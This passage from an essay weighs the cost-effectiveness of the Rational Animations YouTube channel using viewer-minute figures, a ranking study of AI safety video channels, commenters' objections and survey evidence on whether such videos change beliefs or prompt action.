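The channel's row in the spreadsheet can be reconstructed from a recount by Michael Dickens, who commented on the study. He gave Rational Animations about 5 views per dollar, or 0.13 of the average for his ten channels. He then averaged that ratio with the matching ratio for viewer-minutes and got 0.17, so the viewer-minute ratio must have been about 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.23 for Miles. Abramovitch listed Miles at 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, which implies roughly 25 to 30 viewer-minutes per dollar for Rational Animations. At that rate, the $4,395,132 the channel reported in grants works out to around 2 million hours of viewing,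 at a bit over $2 an hour.

That is about three times what adverts would have bought. Abramovitch estimated that a dollar spent promoting existing YouTube videos gets about 8 viewer-minutes, and that a dollar spent paying people the world's average wage to watch would get 10. Neither figure includes the cost of making the videos.

Heavy spending only partly explains Rational Animations' low rank. vidIQ counted 46 videos on the channel in April 2025, which works out at about $96,000 each. AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, had spent about $126,000 on its single main video but got a far larger audience for it. Dickens credited it with 36 views per dollar.

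One hit is weak evidence. Chana Messinger, who works on AI in Context, warned in the comments that people should expect "a lot of regression to the mean". The channel's next big video did worse, with 2.7 million views by the end of 2025 for about $174,000. That is still 15 or 16 views per dollar, about three times the figure for Rational Animations.

Even 5 views per dollar is probably too high. Since the script took every video on a channel, it presumably included Ascani's old Game of Life clip. Without that clip's 5.5 million views, the figure drops below 4. But the study also used grants received as the cost, which would make the figure too low if the studio had not spent all of its 2024 grant by September 2025.

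### Would fairer scores change the ranking?

Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, was surprised that Rational Animations came eighth despite having the most views. He objected to its audience score of 4, compared with 12 for Miles. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Trazzi thought this was mostly because Miles started earliest and shows his face. Trazzi has a point, and some of Miles's fame may also come from narrating for Rational Animations.

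Tripling the audience score triples the adjusted result. Abramovitch gave no channel except Miles's a fidelity score above about 0.5, and the message score cannot exceed 1, which is enough to calculate an upper limit.

| | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Audience score | Fidelity × message | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations, as scored | About 27 | 4 | At most 0.5 | At most 54 |
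| Rational Animations, audience score tripled | About 27 | 12 | At most 0.5 | At most 162 |
| Robert Miles, as scored | About 32 | 12 | 1 | About 380 |

Abramovitch thought good channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. The higher audience score could just about lift Rational Animations into that range, but it would still be well behind Miles. The score would not change the unadjusted rank, which doesn't use audience scores.

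Corrections to other channels' data would lower Rational Animations' rank. Trazzi wrote that the study had undercounted the viewing time of his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. If he is right, his clips rank above Rational Animations, which falls to ninth.

Miles had a bigger complaint. He could find only about $300,000 in grants, less than a third of the cost the study had attributed to him. The study had also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Including those, he counted between 121 and 144 million viewer-minutes, or 400 to 480 per dollar.

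That would make Miles about fifteen times as cost-effective as Rational Animations, but the comparison overstates his advantage. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Computerphile also had its own audience and presumably paid for its own filming. If you count only the 46 million viewer-minutes on Miles's own channel and keep the $1 million cost, he gets 46 viewer-minutes per dollar, less than twice the figure for Rational Animations.

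### Minutes, future views and the next dollar

Several commenters doubted that minutes were the right thing to count. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, because the most important points come first. Abramovitch wasn't sure which he preferred, but said he would pick the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. He asked when anyone had ever acted on a video lasting a minute or less.

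This dispute matters very little for Rational Animations, though it matters a lot for podcasts and TikTok clips. Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar and by two blends of views and minutes, and Rational Animations came ninth each time.

A commenter called Lucia raised a more promising objection, that a video costs money once but can attract viewers for years. The channel's total had reached 34.2 million views by August 2026. Even if you credit all of those views to the money counted in the study and ignore the studio's later spending, you get only about 8 views per dollar.

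The study also measures averages, as Abramovitch acknowledged, but a donor needs to know what the next grant would buy. The channel gained 11.3 million views between April 2025 and August 2026. If it was still spending nearly $1 million a year, it got almost 9 views per dollar and may have become noticeably better value. But its spending in that period isn't public, and some of the views came from older videos and Shorts.

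### Do videos like these change minds?

A commenter called lilly compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases they prevent. Donors to Rational Animations presumably want the videos to change what people believe or do.

The Existential Risk Observatory has tried to measure changes in belief. In *Paper Summary*, Otto (2023) described a study in which his colleague Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch people news videos and articles about AI risk. Before and after, she asked them which events could cause human extinction in the next century. Depending on the video or article, between 26% and 64% of people ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos worked better than articles.

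The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, found increases of roughly 30% to 52% on the same measure. Items from more trusted outlets generally produced larger increases. A YouTube channel could therefore be less effective, since people in the earlier study trusted mainstream media more than YouTube.

These numbers probably overstate what happens in real life. There was no control group, and someone who has just watched a video about AI is likely to have AI in mind when asked about extinction. Commenting on the first study, Peter Wildeford also warned that people recruited through Prolific, the survey platform it used, are unusually liberal and educated. And paid participants are more likely to sit through a video than people browsing YouTube.

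Neither study followed people over time, but Otto later reported, in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's study, that across the Observatory's work an average of 22% of people changed their minds persistently. At 5 views per dollar, a view of a Rational Animations video costs 20 cents. If 22% of views changed someone's mind for good, each changed mind would cost about 90 cents, which is very cheap. If the figure is 1%, each would cost $20. We can't tell from the surveys which figure is closer for this channel.

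In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. This fits Kaufman's view that the first few minutes matter most, though participants may have overstated their concern to the researcher.

More recent data doesn't isolate the effect of videos either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public.

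In the Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted among their top three extinction risks rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in the latest round. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto called the method rough but thought the upward trend was real. ChatGPT and the news coverage around it, rather than animated videos, could explain most of that rise.

### Do viewers act?

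The best evidence on whether viewers act comes from a comparison in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi 2025). Siliconversations, a small channel, released a video urging people to email their political representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. The video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views, so 2,000 emails would have been one for every 700 views, and from what Trazzi heard from both organisations, it led to far fewer.

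This sample seems too small to rank the channels, but it suggests that a video can reach a larger audience and still prompt much less action. Trazzi's explanation was that the whole Siliconversations video was about sending an email, while the other one explained AI risk in general. He added that the larger audience might later do useful things that nobody can easily count. That is plausible, since people often take years to change careers, but one could say the same of any video that gets no response.

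### The case for and against paying for this

The case for expensive animation depends on hit videos. Trazzi argued that making a video 10% better increases how much YouTube promotes it by much more than 10%. The ControlAI video got about six times as many views as the channel's median recent video, so a studio that halved its budget might lose more than half its audience. Chen also noticed that AI in Context had spent the most per video and still scored well, although he had expected cheap videos to win. But AI in Context uses a presenter, so its success is better evidence for high production values than for animation.

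There is also a case for public outreach in general. *Effective AI Outreach* argues that governments acted on climate change only once mass movements had made it politically viable, decades after the science was clear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points to films such as *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth*, which drew attention to nuclear war and climate change. But these films are famous because they worked, so they don't show how often campaigning films fail.

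Videos about extinction risk at least seem to fill a gap. *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, found that the largest category of negative content was about AI ruining art, and that extinction risk was less prominent.

Part of the case against mass outreach is about the message. Todd worries about lasting harm, and titotal's complaint about *That Alien Message* shows how a good story can carry a questionable analogy to a very large audience. Careful writing helps, but a short video will always have to leave out some caveats.

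Whether the money was well spent also depends partly on the audience. 80,000 Hours wants people to consider changing careers, and its *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* acknowledged that the charity still had work to do on the value of each view and on reaching the right people. 80,000 Hours later guessed that time spent watching its videos was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of the same time spent reading its website, though it thought video viewers were less likely to have found the charity otherwise. That hundredfold range could be the difference between a bargain and a waste of money, and the uncertainty applies to Rational Animations at least as much.

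Matt Brooks, another commenter, thought that almost no one acts because of a single video, and that the benefit came from making the idea familiar and getting YouTube or TikTok to recommend similar videos. If he is right, Rational Animations may have helped other channels in ways that no comparison between channels would detect, but a cheaper video could have the same effect.

Donors could also fund other outreach. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed training twenty people for three months, and claimed that AI safety videos average about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, more than four times the figure for Rational Animations. The Frame Fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reported that its first group had grown their audiences and found further funding. Both programmes were promoting themselves, and Mox's average comes from established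 channels, which new creators may not match.

The study's scores also reflect one particular goal. A donor who shares the broader aims in *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021) could reasonably value the channel more than Abramovitch did. Rational Animations has apparently not responded publicly to the ranking.

Nick Laing, who commented on the study, loves the channel and shows its videos to groups of friends. He thought Abramovitch had probably scored its quality too low, but he was still "gobsmacked" that it had spent over $4 million. He said he would probably rather fund 80,000 Hours if it could keep making videos even a tenth as good as its first for $100,000 each. The viewing figures seem to support that choice for a donor who mainly wants to reach many people.
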